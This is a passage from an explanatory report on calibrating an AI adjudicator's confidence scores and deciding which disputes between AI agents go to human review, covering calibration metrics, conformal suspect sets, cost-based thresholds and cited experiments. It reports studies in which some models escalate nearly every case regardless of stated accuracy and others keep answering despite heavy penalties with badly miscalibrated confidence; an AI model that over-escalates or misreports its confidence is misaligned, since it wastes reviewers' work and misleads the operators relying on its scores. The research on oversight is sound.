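Here n is the total number of cases, n_b the number in group b, a_b the share of those that were right, and m_b their mean confidence. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (c_i − Y_i)²

For both measures, lower is better.

An adjudicator that gives every finding a confidence of 70%, and is right 70% of the time, has an ECE of zero. But its scores can't help an operator decide which cases to send to a human, because they are all the same. The adjudicator lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to correct findings than to wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for scores that do no better than chance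 and 1 when every correct finding scores higher than every wrong one.

The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating strong cases from weak ones, plus a term that depends only on how often the system is right overall.

There is one measurement of discrimination for failure attribution, in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted errors in runs on maths problems, then asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each part of a failed run was to contain the decisive error. The AUROC was 0.519, barely above chance, even though the prompt included the correct answer to the problem. Averaging four prompts with different roles raised it to 0.554, and training a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B, on such runs raised it to 0.762. The test measured how well scores rank steps within logs, while routing needs a ranking of rulings,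 and GPT-4o-mini is small and old. Still, scores this weak can't support routing, because calibration rescales scores but can't add information they lack.

### Two hundred rehearsal cases

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an operator has run its adjudicator on 200 rehearsal cases, which are past or synthetic disputes with known answers, and the rulings don't affect any party.

| Cases | Mean confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
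|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.95 | 68 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 70 | 0.80 | 49 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 30 | 60% | 0.00 |

The calibration error is (80 × 0.10 + 70 × 0.10 + 50 × 0) / 200 = 0.075. Rulings with a score of 0.95 were correct only 85% of the time, so the top group of 80 contained 12 wrong rulings instead of the 4 that the score implied.

With 80 cases, the true rate behind the 85% could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 91%. Chance also inflates the calibration error. A perfectly calibrated adjudicator, tested on groups of these sizes, would show an error of about 0.035 on average, so roughly half of the 0.075 might be noise. The error also depends on how the operator groups the cases. Lin and colleagues warn that the number of groups, and whether they cover equal ranges of scores or contain equal numbers of cases, can change which of two methods looks better.

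If every case in a group has that group's mean confidence, the Brier score is 0.192. An adjudicator that gave every case 0.735, the overall share of correct findings, would score 0.195. This adjudicator is overconfident, and although its scores vary, they are hardly better than a constant. Replacing the three scores with 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 lowers the Brier score to about 0.185. The remaining error comes from weak discrimination (the AUROC is 0.64), which recalibration cannot fix.

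The operator in the grinder case sends everything below 0.90 to a human. With the raw scores, it would automate the 80 cases in the top group and get 12 wrong, but with the repaired scores it would automate none. The second result is accurate, because nothing in these 200 cases shows that the adjudicator can identify findings that are right 90% of the time.

### How to repair the scores

The standard repairs all use the calibration set to fit a rule that converts a raw score into a probability. The operator then has to test the rule on other cases. Replacing each group's score in the table with that group's share of correct findings gives a calibration error of exactly zero on those same 200 cases, but this doesn't show that the rule will work on new ones.

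**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve. It converts the score c to log-odds, x = ln(c / (1 − c)), and then sets the probability to 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)). A fitting program chooses the values of a and b that make the observed right and wrong findings most likely. On the 200 cases, a is about 0.53 and b about 0.16, which turns 0.95 into 0.85, 0.80 into 0.71 and 0.60 into 0.59. The method needs the least data when the true relationship has this shape, because every case helps to fit the same two numbers. A couple of hundred cases can give a usable curve, although its ends will be uncertain. If the true relationship has another shape, more data won't remove the resulting error.

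**Temperature scaling** adjusts the probabilities of several suspects with a single number, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1.3 turns the grinder case's raw scores of 0.83, 0.11 and 0.06 into 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The order of the suspects never changes, so the adjudicator names the same agent with less confidence. Fitting one number takes even fewer cases than fitting two, but the correction is less flexible. Fitted to the findings in the table, it would lower 0.95 and 0.80 by about the right amount, but it would also lower 0.60, which needed no correction, to 0.56.

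**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score and, wherever accuracy falls as the score rises, merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their combined average. Suppose four groups of equal size, in order of rising score, had accuracies of 60%, 75%, 65% and 85%. The middle two are out of order, so both become 70%. The method can fit almost any rising pattern, but it also fits noise in small samples. A common rule of thumb is to have about a thousand cases before using it.

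**Binning** replaces each score with the share of correct findings in its group, as in the repaired table. Estimating a rate near 90% to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 140 cases in a single group, and estimating it to within 3 points takes about 380. Ten groups with the 5-point margin would need about 1,400 cases, more than seven times the number of logs in the Who&When benchmark.

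These methods can disagree about whether a case should go to a human. Suppose a new dispute arrives with a raw score of 0.99. Binning puts it in the top group and gives 0.85, so it goes to a human. Platt scaling extends its curve and gives 0.93, so the software rules alone. Because the curve was fitted to only 200 cases, the plausible range around that 0.93 is about 0.82 to 0.97. The operator needs more rehearsal cases with scores near 0.99 to settle the question, whichever method it chooses.

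There are few published examples to follow. Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents. Calibration was the most common property, appearing in 59 of them, but only 4 others fitted an explicit correction of this kind.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose the 80 findings in the top group consist of 60 against sellers' agents, of which 57 were right, and 20 against couriers' agents, of which 11 were right. In total, 68 of the 80 were right, so the repaired probability is 0.85 for every finding and the group's calibration error is zero. But the findings against sellers' agents were right 95% of the time, and those against couriers' agents 55% of the time. A courier's agent blamed at "85%" therefore has a 45% chance of being blamed wrongly, and findings against sellers' agents go to human review more often than they need to.

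A check of this kind needs separate results for each type of agent and, where there are enough cases, for each large party. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with averages within a run, where averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late. But separate groups can be small. A rate of 55% based on 20 findings has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so the operator would have good reason to worry about its courier findings but too little data to correct them. It could send all findings against couriers to a human until more cases come in.

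Calibrating the top suspect's score also doesn't calibrate the other suspects' scores. If the refund depends on whether the buyer's agent was responsible, and that agent's raw score was 0.06, the operator needs to know how often agents with scores near 0.06 turned out to be responsible.

When a ruling rests on a chain of findings, multiplying their probabilities does not reliably give the probability that all of them hold. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which one coin flip decides both steps. Each step has a calibrated probability of one half, so the product is one quarter. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. For five findings that are each 90% likely, multiplication gives 59%, while the true probability that all five hold can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. An operator avoids this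 problem by calibrating the final attribution directly, against cases in which it knows who was responsible.

### Sets of suspects with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of suspects rather than a probability for one suspect, and it guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. It works with any score, including a badly calibrated one.

This example uses 99 calibration cases and a tolerance α of 5%, the share of cases in which the set may miss the responsible agent. Each case's score is 1 minus the adjudicator's confidence in the agent that was truly responsible, so a high score means the adjudicator had little confidence in the right answer. The cutoff is the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, where n is the number of calibration cases and the brackets mean rounding up. Here, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th score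 is 0.90, the set for a new case includes every agent whose own score is at most 0.90, which means a confidence of at least 0.10. In the grinder case, the set includes the seller's agent (confidence 0.83) and the shipping agent (0.11) but not the buyer's agent (0.06).

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case is like the old ones, the score of its truly responsible agent is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when old and new scores are ranked together. It has a 95% chance of being in the first 95, and whenever it is, the set contains that agent. In general, assuming no ties, the probability that the set contains the responsible agent lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

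The position k can't be larger than the number of cases, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. That means 19 cases for a tolerance of 5% and 99 for a tolerance of 1%. With fewer cases, only a set that contains every agent meets the guarantee. The minimum is a poor target because, with 19 cases, the single worst score sets the cut-off, and the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. About one operator in seven with 19 cases would get sets that contain the responsible agent less than 90% of the time, and would have no way of knowing it.

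"Like the old ones" means that the cases are exchangeable, so every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewording only the new questions can break exchangeability, even if the meaning stays the same. Rehearsal cases that staff wrote in tidy prose may therefore be a poor guide to claims that agents file in their own style. The paper also proves that rewording every case, old and new, restores exchangeability if rewording a text twice yields the same range of versions as rewording it once. An operator could try this by passing all claims through the same rewriting step, but it wouldn't help with fifty claims that stem from one faulty update at one shop, or with agents that change after calibration.

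### Conformal sets for agent logs

Feng and colleagues apply the method to the steps of a failed run and, like Chen and colleagues, look for the earliest unrecoverable error. A plain conformal set could contain steps 2, 9 and 31, which is awkward for someone reading the log, so Feng and colleagues designed sets that always contain consecutive steps.

A model scores each step for how likely it is to be the decisive error. The score of a run of consecutive steps is the sum of their scores divided by the length of the whole log. **Left filtering** removes steps from the start until the rest scores no more than a cut-off. **Right filtering** does the same from the end. **Two-way filtering** does both separately and keeps the steps that survive both. For each calibration case, the researchers find the smallest cut-off at which the labelled step survives. They sort these values and use the one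 at position k as the cut-off for new logs. The same guarantee follows from the same counting argument.

In an invented example, a log has five steps with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.25. Left filtering keeps steps 3 to 5, because their scores add up to 1.2, which divided by five is 0.24. It removes steps 1 and 2, because adding step 2 would raise the result to 0.28. Right filtering keeps steps 1 to 3, which come to 0.22, and removes steps 4 and 5, because adding step 4 would also give 0.28. Only step 3 survives both filters. A cut-off of 0.28 would leave steps 2 to 4, and a cut-off of 0.20 would leave none. When no steps are left, Feng and colleagues suggest returning the single most suspicious step.

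That last rule is harmless for a developer, who loses a few minutes if the step turns out not to be at fault. In a dispute, it would make finding no acceptable suspect look the same as finding exactly one. An operator would do better to send empty sets to a human.

The researchers tested the method on the human-labelled Who&When logs and on 4,800 synthetic failures. They made the synthetic failures by running two agent systems, DyLAN and MACNET, on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. In each run they picked a step at random, instructed the agent to make an error there, and kept the run if it failed. They used 4,000 runs to train the small Qwen model and the other 800 for calibration and testing. They also built versions of the GSM8K data in which most errors came early, in the middle or late.

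On the MATH problems, coverage met its target over 1,000 random splits of the data. This confirms the arithmetic, because random splits make the calibration and test cases exchangeable by construction. The share of each log that the sets ruled out is more informative. At 80% coverage, which allows one miss in five, two-way filtering removed 59% to 63% of the steps where planted errors clustered in the middle. On the human-labelled logs of real failures, the best method was right filtering, which removed about 31% of the steps and left a reader with more than two thirds of the log.

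Feng and colleagues report as an advantage that filtering works about as well with a crude score as with a trained one. GPT-4o-mini's scores, which hardly separated faulty steps from sound ones, gave almost the same reduction as the trained model's. This is probably because the sets mostly reflect where errors usually occur. Right filtering works best on Who&When because errors there tend to come early. Relying on position is a sensible shortcut for debugging, but a party to a dispute could fairly object if the software cleared its opponent for acting late in the log, where errors are rare.

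The guarantee applies to steps, but a ruling has to name an agent. If the set contains the decisive step, the agents that took the steps in the set include the responsible one, so coverage for agents is at least as high as for steps. A set can also contain agents instead of steps, as in the grinder example.

### Why one remaining suspect isn't enough

It seems natural to use these sets to route cases, so that the software rules when only one suspect remains and a human handles the rest. Feng and colleagues don't propose this use, but its limit follows from their guarantee.

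With a tolerance of 5%, the sets miss the responsible agent in at most 5% of all cases. Suppose 40% of cases end with a single suspect. Out of 1,000 disputes, the software decides 400, and up to 50 sets may miss. Nothing in the guarantee prevents all 50 misses from falling among the 400. The error rate among the decided cases could then be 50/400, or 12.5%. In general, for a tolerance α and a share s of cases with one suspect,

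error rate among decided cases ≤ α / s

If only 20% of cases end with one suspect, the limit is 25%, and if only 10% do, it is 50%. The operator could truthfully claim "95% coverage" on its website in all of these examples.

The worst case is plausible because misses tend to occur in the small sets. A set that contains all three agents can't miss if one of them was responsible. A small set misses when the adjudicator is very confident in the wrong agent, as it was in 12 of the 80 top cases in the table.

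Suppose 40% of cases end with one suspect. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% among them, the operator would need a tolerance of 2%, and therefore at least 49 calibration cases. But a stricter tolerance keeps more suspects in each set, so fewer cases end with one. If the share drops from 40% to 25%, the limit on their error rate rises to 8%, and the operator has to tighten the tolerance again. An operator that cares about the rulings its software makes alone has to measure the error rate on those cases when it sets the threshold.

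## Where should the line between automatic ruling and human review lie?

Decision theory gives a formula for the best threshold in each case, based on what a review costs, how much harm a wrong ruling would do, and how often the reviewer would also get the case wrong. Experiments on whether language models follow such a formula use exam questions and recorded decisions about loans, hotel bookings, films and online comments. The methods for setting a threshold from data come from work on automated judging. None of this evidence concerns disputes between AI agents.

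### The cost rule

The problem is older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise characters and gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, where the machine declines to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when to reject. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI agent that can act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person.

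Let p be the calibrated probability that the ruling is right, c the cost of a review and w the cost of a wrong ruling. An automatic ruling costs nothing if it is right and w if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p)w. A review costs c, if the reviewer is always right. The operator should therefore escalate when c is less than (1 − p)w, which is the same as

p < 1 − c/w

If a review costs $20 and a wrong ruling costs $200, the threshold for ruling automatically is a 0.90 probability that the ruling is correct. The operator in the grinder case used this threshold. At a probability of 0.74, ruling automatically would cost $52 on average, $32 more than a review.

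*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, estimates c by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly rate. The experts who labelled the Who&When logs took 27 minutes per log, which at $45 an hour comes to about $20.

The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in the scores. If every score is 0.10 too high, a threshold of 0.90 works like one of 0.80. The software then rules on cases whose true probability is between 0.80 and 0.90, which cost $20 to $40 each on average, while a review costs $20.

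### A reviewer who can be wrong

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the reviewer errs with probability h and that this error also costs w. Escalation then costs c + hw on average, and the operator should escalate when

p < 1 − h − c/w

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one. Neither Shaikh nor DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply the threshold to disputes reviewed by fallible humans, so using it there is an extrapolation.

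The next table assumes that a review costs $20, the reviewer errs 5% of the time, and an error costs the sum in dispute. The last two columns give the average cost of each option when the calibrated probability is 0.90.

| Sum in dispute | Threshold | Automatic ruling at 0.90 | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.28 | $3.00 | $21.50 |
| $200 | 0.85 | $20.00 | $30.00 |
| $2,000 | 0.94 | $200.00 | $120.00 |

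If one of three agents must be responsible, the most likely one has a probability of at least one third. The software should therefore rule on every $30 dispute, however unsure it is.

No single confidence threshold suits all three sums. If an operator used 0.85 everywhere, software would rule on a $2,000 dispute at 0.90, which costs $80 more on average than a review. A $30 dispute at 0.74 would go to a person at an average cost of $21.50, when an automatic ruling would cost $7.80. A limit on value alone, like the one in Agent Legal Context's draft, ignores confidence. A $1,000 limit would leave the grinder case with software and send a $2,000 dispute at 0.99 to a person, at an average cost of $120 instead of $20.

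Varying the threshold is a standard extension of Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), for instance, gives a version in which the cost of declining to answer differs from case to case. However, varying the threshold requires better calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An operator with one threshold therefore needs accurate probabilities only near it, while an operator whose thresholds run from 0.28 to 0.94 needs them over most of the scale.

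As the sum in dispute grows, the threshold approaches 1 − h, or 0.95 here, but never exceeds it. Under the formula, software with a confidence of 0.96 should rule on a million-dollar dispute, because the reviewer would be wrong more often than the software. That result looks absurd mainly because it assumes a $20 review, which nobody would use for a dispute that large. A $2,000 review with an error rate of 1% would raise the threshold to 0.988.

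The error rate h can also differ between cases of the same value. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general rule for two classifiers in sequence, under which the first passes a case to the second when the second's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of using the second. A threshold on the first classifier's confidence does just as well if the second is equally reliable on every case, but it can do much worse if the second is a specialist or if some cases have unreliable labels.

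Disputes are likely to have both problems. Take two $200 disputes. In the first, the software is 88% sure, and the reviewer can ask for a signed message that would settle the matter 99% of the time. The threshold is 0.89, so the case should go to the reviewer. In the second, the software is only 60% sure, but the instruction was so vague that a reviewer would match the reference answer only 65% of the time. The threshold is 0.55, so the software should rule. A single threshold of 0.85 would route both cases the wrong way. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) describe a natural remedy: train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare that probability with the first model's confidence.

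### What the sum in dispute leaves out

Setting w equal to the sum in dispute is convenient but can greatly understate the cost of a wrong ruling. A $200 refund may be trivial for a large shop, but a small courier blamed for the same parcel might also lose $800 of bookings. A wrong ruling against the courier would then cost it $1,000, and the threshold for ruling against the courier rises from 0.85 to 0.93.

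Unequal costs of error should affect only whether the system or a human decides the case. If the operator also used them to choose whom to blame, it could blame the less likely suspect. Suppose the courier is at fault with probability 0.55 and the shop with probability 0.45, and wrongly blaming the courier costs $1,000 while wrongly blaming the shop costs $200. Blaming the courier then has an expected cost of 0.45 × $1,000, or $450, and blaming the shop has an expected cost of 0.55 × $200, or $110. The ruling with the lower expected cost is against the shop, although the shop is probably innocent. Under the standard theory, this is the correct ruling. That makes sense for a spam filter, but a party to a dispute could rightly object that it lost because wrongly blaming it costs less.

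Errors can also repeat. If the adjudicator misreads one shop's log format, it may make the same mistake in 500 disputes of $30 each, for a total of $15,000. The rule evaluates each case separately, so it sends none of them to a person, even though a single $20 review could expose the mistake. Dishonest buyers could also exploit the rule once they learned that nobody reviews small claims. An operator could respond by reviewing the first few cases of any new kind, whatever their value, and by having people audit a random sample of automatic rulings.

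Reputation and precedent are harder to value in money. A shop that loses one dispute unfairly may leave the platform, and a ruling on what "delivered" means may settle hundreds of later claims. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) discusses an alternative for when the harm from a wrong ruling and the expense of a human review can't be measured in the same units. The operator sets a maximum error rate for automated rulings, such as 2%, and automates as many cases as it can within that limit. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can instead fix the automation rate and minimise the errors. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on each case's expected loss.

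A confidence threshold below 0.98 can still meet a target error rate of 2%. If the software's ruling has a 0.99 probability of being correct in 90 cases and a 0.90 probability in another 10, it will get 1.9 of the 100 wrong on average, so a threshold of 0.90 meets the target. The lower threshold means fewer cases need human review, but the parties in those 10 cases face a 10% risk of a wrong ruling when the advertised error rate is 2%.

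An adjudicator's overall error rate determines the minimum share of cases it must escalate to humans to meet a target error rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives this minimum for any system whose rulings are simply right or wrong as (μ − α) / (1 − α), where μ is the error rate on all cases and α is the target. An adjudicator that is right 70% of the time and wants at most 2% errors must escalate at least 0.28/0.98, or 29%, of its cases. Escalating only 29% would be enough only if its scores ranked nearly every wrong ruling below every right one. Failure-attribution scores are far less accurate than that, so the real share would be much larger.

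### Should the model apply the threshold itself?

An operator could state the costs in the adjudicator's instructions and let the model decide when to escalate, or use ordinary code to compare the model's score with the threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families make this choice. The models had to predict recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set of decisions, about whom a self-driving car should save, served as a check.

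In the main tests, the model first made a prediction using a hint with a stated accuracy, for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Varying the accuracy in the hint let the researchers estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

These thresholds ranged from about 53% to over 100%. They were 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted line crossed the halfway mark above 100%, which implies that they would escalate most cases even when the hint indicated certainty. The test instructions stated no costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But an operator that let the model set the threshold and then replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini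 would unintentionally lower it by 38 percentage points.

The researchers also measured how often the models escalated without the hint, then worked out which stated accuracy would have produced the same rate. This implied accuracy was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and a real accuracy of 78%, but its implied accuracy was up to 38 points too low in some conditions and up to 27 points too high in others.

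Better instructions helped. The table shows how often two models chose the option with the lower expected penalty when the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation, which puts the correct threshold at 75%.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

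According to the paper's introduction, stating the costs has no effect by itself. That is consistent with the results for Qwen3.5-9B, but GPT-5-mini improved by 11 points. Even so, one line of code comparing the accuracy given in the hint with 75% would score 100% by definition.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1. The fine-tuned model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training. Without the hint, its score on the hotel and loan data fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The training taught the model arithmetic that code can already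 do, but it couldn't supply the accuracy, which has to come from calibration.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Models earned one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one, and got zero for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, even when instructed to use their confidence to decide.

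The researchers then applied the correct threshold from outside to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard questions, this raised all ten models' average scores for penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to just below zero. Every model still scored below zero, the score of a system that never answers. Their stated confidence was off by 47 to 85 points on average, and an outside threshold can't fix that. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that such gaps arise partly because stated confidence follows whether the model will later commit to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right.

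These results support putting the threshold in code, provided the code compares it with a calibrated probability rather than the raw score. But many of the models tested were small or date from 2025, and newer ones may follow cost instructions better. Even if they do, putting the threshold in code would let the parties read it in the terms and an auditor check that the system applied it.

### How many test cases a threshold needs

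The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimates, as they always are in practice. *SCOPE* (2026), which deals with language models as judges, adds that better calibration or discrimination does not by itself guarantee a given error rate among the accepted judgments. An operator therefore has to run the software on cases with known answers and count its errors among those above the threshold.

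A low error count can be luck, so the operator needs an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate that is still plausible given the count. If the true error rate is R, the chance of seeing n cases in a row without an error is (1 − R)ⁿ. For R = 2% and n = 149, that is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 4.9%. An adjudicator that is wrong at least 2% of the time would therefore get all 149 cases right less than 5% of the time, so 149 cases without an error support "at most 2% wrong" with 95% confidence. A limit of 5% takes 59 cases without an error, and a limit of 1% takes 299.

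When there are errors, the upper bound is the error rate at which that many errors or fewer would have a probability of only 5%. Supporting the same 2% limit takes 236 cases if one ruling is wrong and 313 if two are. For the top group of 80 rehearsal cases in the earlier example, which had 12 errors, the bound is about 23%.

Only cases that the software would decide automatically count, so if 40% of cases are above the threshold, the operator needs about 373 rehearsal cases to get 149 that count. An adjudicator that is wrong 1% of the time, half the permitted rate, still has only a 22% chance of deciding all 149 without an error. An operator that expects to pass should therefore collect several times 149 such cases and allow for a few errors.

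The labels have to be very accurate too. If the humans who supplied them were wrong 5% of the time, a perfect adjudicator would seem to be wrong in 5% of cases and would pass the 149-case test about one time in 2,000.

If thresholds vary with the sum in dispute, the operator can test the whole rule at once, because the bound applies to any rule fixed in advance. The operator should still check the error rate for large disputes separately. If these make up 5% of automated cases, the software could get a fifth of them wrong and add only one percentage point to the overall error rate.

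### Trying several thresholds on the same cases

An operator will usually want to try many thresholds and keep the lowest that passes, because it automates the most cases. But each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold that is too low. With 20 independent tests of inadequate thresholds, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. Tests on the same cases share much of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The same problem arises from trying several prompts or models on one set of cases and keeping the best.

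The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at 0.25%, which takes 297 cases without an error instead of 149.

Fixed-sequence testing largely avoids that drawback. The operator lists its thresholds in advance, tests them from strictest to least strict until one fails, and uses the last one that passed. Suppose 0.90 is the first threshold on the list that is too low. The operator can choose a threshold that is too low only if 0.90 passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. If 0.90 fails, the operator never tests the lower thresholds. No further correction is needed, however long the list is.

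This method can fail at its first step. If the strictest threshold is 0.999 and only 30 cases reach it, that threshold can't pass even if all 30 rulings are correct, and the procedure ends with nothing automated. The operator should start with a threshold that it expects enough cases to reach, and choose it before seeing which rulings were right.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) combines these steps for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The system rules only when its confidence is above a threshold set by fixed-sequence testing with an exact confidence bound.

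To get a better confidence score, the researchers simulate a panel of annotators. They show the model a few example judgments from one annotator, record the probability it gives to each text, repeat this with other annotators' examples, and average the results. With five simulated annotators, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on one set of chatbot answers fell from 0.22 to 0.10, and its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.72.

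The system then works as a cascade. The small model Mistral-7B judges first and passes the pair to GPT-3.5-turbo if its confidence is too low. GPT-3.5-turbo can in turn pass the pair to GPT-4-turbo, and if GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. "Escalate" in the title therefore means passing a case to a stronger model, but an operator could send the cases left without a verdict to a person.

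For the guarantee, the operator chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority on the pairs the system judges, and a permitted chance of missing it, here 10%. The researchers tested this on summaries of online posts and on chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. For each, they split the data at random 1,000 times, used 500 pairs in each split for calibration, and counted how often the system met the target on the rest.

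| Method | Summaries, target 90%: share judged | Runs that met the target | Chatbot answers, target 85%: share judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration pairs | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
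| Cascade with a confidence bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows the results when an operator treats raw confidence as a probability, and the third shows the results when it skips the bound. Without the bound, an operator that picks the lowest threshold with an observed error rate just within the target will exceed the target on new cases about half the time. The cascade judged about as many pairs and met the target in about 91% of runs, close to the guaranteed 90%.

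Jung and colleagues also calibrated the system on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. That is encouraging, but all the answers came from the same website and involved the same kind of task.

These targets are loose for disputes. At 85% to 90% agreement, 10% to 15% of automatic verdicts go against the human majority, and the system still left around 40% of the pairs undecided. The models are old, and newer judges could probably decide more cases at the same target. But a 2% limit is far stricter. The guarantee also holds only on average across all accepted cases.

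The researchers also collected three to five human judgments on each of a sample of chatbot pairs. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on the pairs that the system judged, and 82% on those it declined. Escalated cases may therefore also be the hardest for reviewers, in which case an operator that measured h on ordinary cases would set it too low. If h were 18% instead of 5%, the threshold for a $200 dispute would fall from 0.85 to 0.72, and the software would rule on the grinder case itself, because its confidence there is 0.74. The chatbot result may not carry over to such disputes, though, because a preference between two chatbot answers is partly a matter of taste, and the grinder's reviewer could ask the courier for a message that the software never saw. The operator needs to measure its reviewers' errors on the cases it escalates.

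*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the method by sending uncertain cases to a second mode of automated evaluation before abstaining. Its limit on wrong verdicts holds for the two thresholds together. It judged more cases than a system that could only abstain when uncertain. A dispute system could use its second attempt to request the missing record, as the reviewer did in the grinder case.

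*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among more than two candidates, which suits a dispute between a buyer, a shop and a courier. The method first produces a shortlist that contains the right answer with a guaranteed probability, much like the conformal sets of suspects. A separate test then checks whether one name on the list can be certified. If not, the method abstains or escalates the case to a reviewer, who starts with the shortlist.

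## How well has routing by confidence worked in tests?

Routing by confidence has been tested in the settlement of prediction markets, the automated judging of chatbot answers, and failure attribution at a computing centre's help service, but none of these tests involved a dispute. In the market and chatbot tests, software decided between a quarter and two thirds of the cases alone and was right on about 93% to 98% of those.

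### Settling prediction markets

A prediction market can pay out only after someone has decided whether the event happened. On Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, staff check this against sources named in advance. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether language models could do this job, using 1,189 yes-or-no questions that Kalshi had already settled. A search engine collected up to ten sources per question, and DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model each received the same sources. The OpenAI model is named GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its results tables. All three models are small or old by current standards.

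Each model gave an answer, its reasons and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the first arrangement, Kota counted the three votes, either equally or weighted by confidence. In the second, each model read the other two models' answers and reasons and could revise its own answer before voting.

The best single model was right on 82.42% of the questions, the equal vote on 82.93% and the weighted vote on 83.43%. The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than the best single model. Kota calls this difference statistically significant, but the results include no significance test against the best single model, only tests comparing the voting methods with each other and with the debate.

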